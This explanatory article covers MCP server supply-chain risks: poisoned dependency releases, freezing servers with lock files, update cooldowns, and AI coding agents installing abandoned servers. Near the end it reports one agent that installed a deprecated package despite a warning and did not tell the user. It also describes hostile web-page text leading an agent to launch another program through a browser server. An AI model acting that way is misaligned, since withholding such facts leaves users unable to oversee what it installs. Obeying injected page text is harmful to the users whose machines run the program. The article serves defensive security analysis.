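Checks for known flaws can also miss a package's dependencies. For *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not*, the security vendor Bindfort checked 31 MCP packages and found one problem in the packages themselves and 69 in their dependencies. The sample is small, Bindfort has an interest in the result, and 20 of the 31 packages had no findings.

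### How much a rebuild risks

Most new versions of a dependency are harmless, and many fix something, but a rebuild can fetch a malicious release if it runs while one is available. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes a case in which uvx fetched a malicious version of a dependency minutes after attackers uploaded it. FutureSearch later counted 47,000 downloads of that release in 46 minutes.

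A machine that rebuilds its server at a random time once every two days (2,880 minutes) has about a 1.6% chance of doing so during those 46 minutes. If a company has 100 such machines that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one installs the hostile version is 1 − 0.984^100, or about 80%.

### Twenty-three of 35 servers

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could pull in new code from a public registry. (This is a different 23 from the packages that changed on the workstation.)

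Corelight chose the sample, so the 66% figure doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. It also combines servers that fetch dependencies at every launch with servers that fetch them only when someone installs the server or builds its image (a packaged copy of a program and its environment). The second kind is considerably less risky because it stays the same until someone reinstalls or rebuilds it. Help Net Security doesn't report how many servers were of each kind.

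Lagermann adds that every administrator he has talked to used at least one server with this problem, but he doesn't say how many administrators that was. This is also less surprising than it sounds, because if 66% of servers have the problem, an administrator who picks five at random has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one.

Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that share them. In response to the review, one company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for this problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

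### Five frozen servers

Corelight then froze five servers. For each one, the team:

- pinned the server to a commit
- installed it once, from a lock file with hashes
- started the installed program directly, without a launcher
- turned off update checks.

For the ledger server, the change to the AI application's configuration might look like this:

```json
{ "before": { "command": "uvx",
              "args": ["ledger-server@2.1.0"] },
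  "after":  { "command": "/opt/ledger/.venv/bin/ledger-server" } }
```

Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time. This was an easier test than it may seem, because a server that is never rebuilt is unlikely to change. The unfrozen server is a better comparison: at one build every two days, it would have gone through about seven builds in the same time.

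Corelight compared lists of packages, which would presumably still have matched if malware had altered a file without changing its package's version. A frozen server therefore also needs its files checked at load time.

The `uv run` command in Astral's package manager, uv, can also update a lock file automatically before starting a program. Astral's *Locking and syncing* describes two options that prevent this. With `--locked`, uv stops with an error if the lock file no longer matches the project's declarations, and with `--frozen`, it uses the lock file without checking.

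### The cost of freezing

Freezing a server's dependencies also preserves any flaws in them. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions uvx would have installed that day, presumably because the maintainers had not updated the lock file for some time. An older version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and Corelight's figure doesn't show how many of the 40 had known flaws.

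A lock file doesn't show this. uv doesn't treat a lock file as outdated when new package versions appear, so someone has to decide to update it.

#### Example – a fix for the cryptography library

The company freezes the ledger server on 1 October with `crypto-library` 46.0.1. On 10 October, the library's developers discover that this version sometimes accepts forged signatures, and they fix it in 46.0.2. A colleague who still uses uvx gets the fix automatically at the next rebuild, but the frozen server will sometimes accept forged signatures until an administrator notices and updates the library.

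The administrator can upgrade a single package with `uv lock --upgrade-package crypto-library`, which keeps the other packages at their locked versions where possible. A reviewer then has to look at one changed package, or a few, instead of 40. This helps because lock files are long. Willison (2026), in *What's new in pip 26.1*, locked two Python packages and got a file of 519 lines.

#### Between frozen and newest

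Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice on when to update. Someone checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night, and an affected server gets an update the next morning. Few companies are likely to do this by hand for every server, but programs can do part of it. uv's experimental `uv audit` command checks a project's packages for known vulnerabilities. Astral is also testing a version for installed tools, which uses lock files uv records at installation.

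Another approach is a waiting period, or cooldown, for new versions, like Dependabot's. Since April 2026, pip has offered one too. Willison tried it three days after releasing version 0.31 of one of his programs. When he asked for a version at least four days old, pip installed 0.30. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends a wait of 24 to 72 hours and one-time approval for every new dependency.

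| Policy | Hostile release, withdrawn after 46 minutes | Fix for a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Newest versions at each rebuild | Installs it if a rebuild falls in that time | Arrives at the next rebuild |
| Frozen, without reviews | Does not install it | Never arrives |
| Frozen, with a nightly audit | Installs it only if someone updates in that time | Arrives after the audit, if a database lists the flaw |
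| Newest versions after a four-day wait | Does not install it | Arrives at least four days late |

For the finance agent, the third policy combined with a short wait seems best, because the server can make payments and rarely changes. An administrator can skip the wait for an urgent fix after reading what changed. Automatic updates may be good enough for a test server without access to anything important.

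### Genuine servers that nobody maintains

All of these policies depend on somebody still publishing fixes. Glow Labs, the research group at security company Glow, studied transcripts of AI coding sessions and found agents installing abandoned MCP servers. Help Net Security reported the finding in November 2026 in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*.

In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub MCP server without naming a package. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic. That server's repository is archived, with a notice that it will get no security updates. Glow found the same pattern in several coding tools and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

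In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. Glow looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't show how often agents do this.

#### Flaws without a fix

Glow found four serious flaws in these old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Hostile text on a web page can lead the agent to start a different program through this server, and the user's permission for web browsing also covers starting that program. Glow had seen no attacks. When it reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that the server had been unmaintained since May 2025 and that they would not release a fix from that repository.

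Most of the checks a careful company might make would give reassuring answers about the browser server:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Does the package come from the publisher it names? | Yes |
| Does its hash match the registry's? | Yes |
| Is this the newest version? | Yes, because there won't be another |
| Does a vulnerability database list the flaw? | No, the four flaws have no CVE numbers |
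| Does anyone still maintain it? | No |

A lock file would only preserve the flaw. The nightly audit in the previous table would not find it either.

#### Getting rid of an abandoned package

The deprecated packages that Glow counted are still in use. They have had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm since July 2025. Automated builds and repeated downloads probably account for many of these, so the number of people who use the packages is much smaller.

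The owners can't simply delete them. npm lets owners remove an established package only if it has a single owner, no other public package depends on it and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in one week. Owners can deprecate a package, which displays a warning, but npm's launcher, npx, still installs it. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received the deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

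Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, wants AI applications to refuse deprecated servers, or at least warn the user about them, including those already installed. He thinks retraining models to remove the old names would be too expensive. Many coding tools already let security companies add a check that runs before the agent executes a command, and the model can't ignore it.

The accounts company's trust policy therefore also has to cover whether a server is still maintained. Before approving a server, an administrator can check whether its repository is archived, whether npm lists it as deprecated and whether the service's owner offers its own server. The administrator has to repeat these checks from time to time, because maintainers can abandon a server long after the company has approved it. Astral's `uv audit` reports deprecated status, but only if the owner has marked the package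 as deprecated. The browser server's maintainers had archived its code more than a year earlier and were still only considering a deprecation notice on npm.
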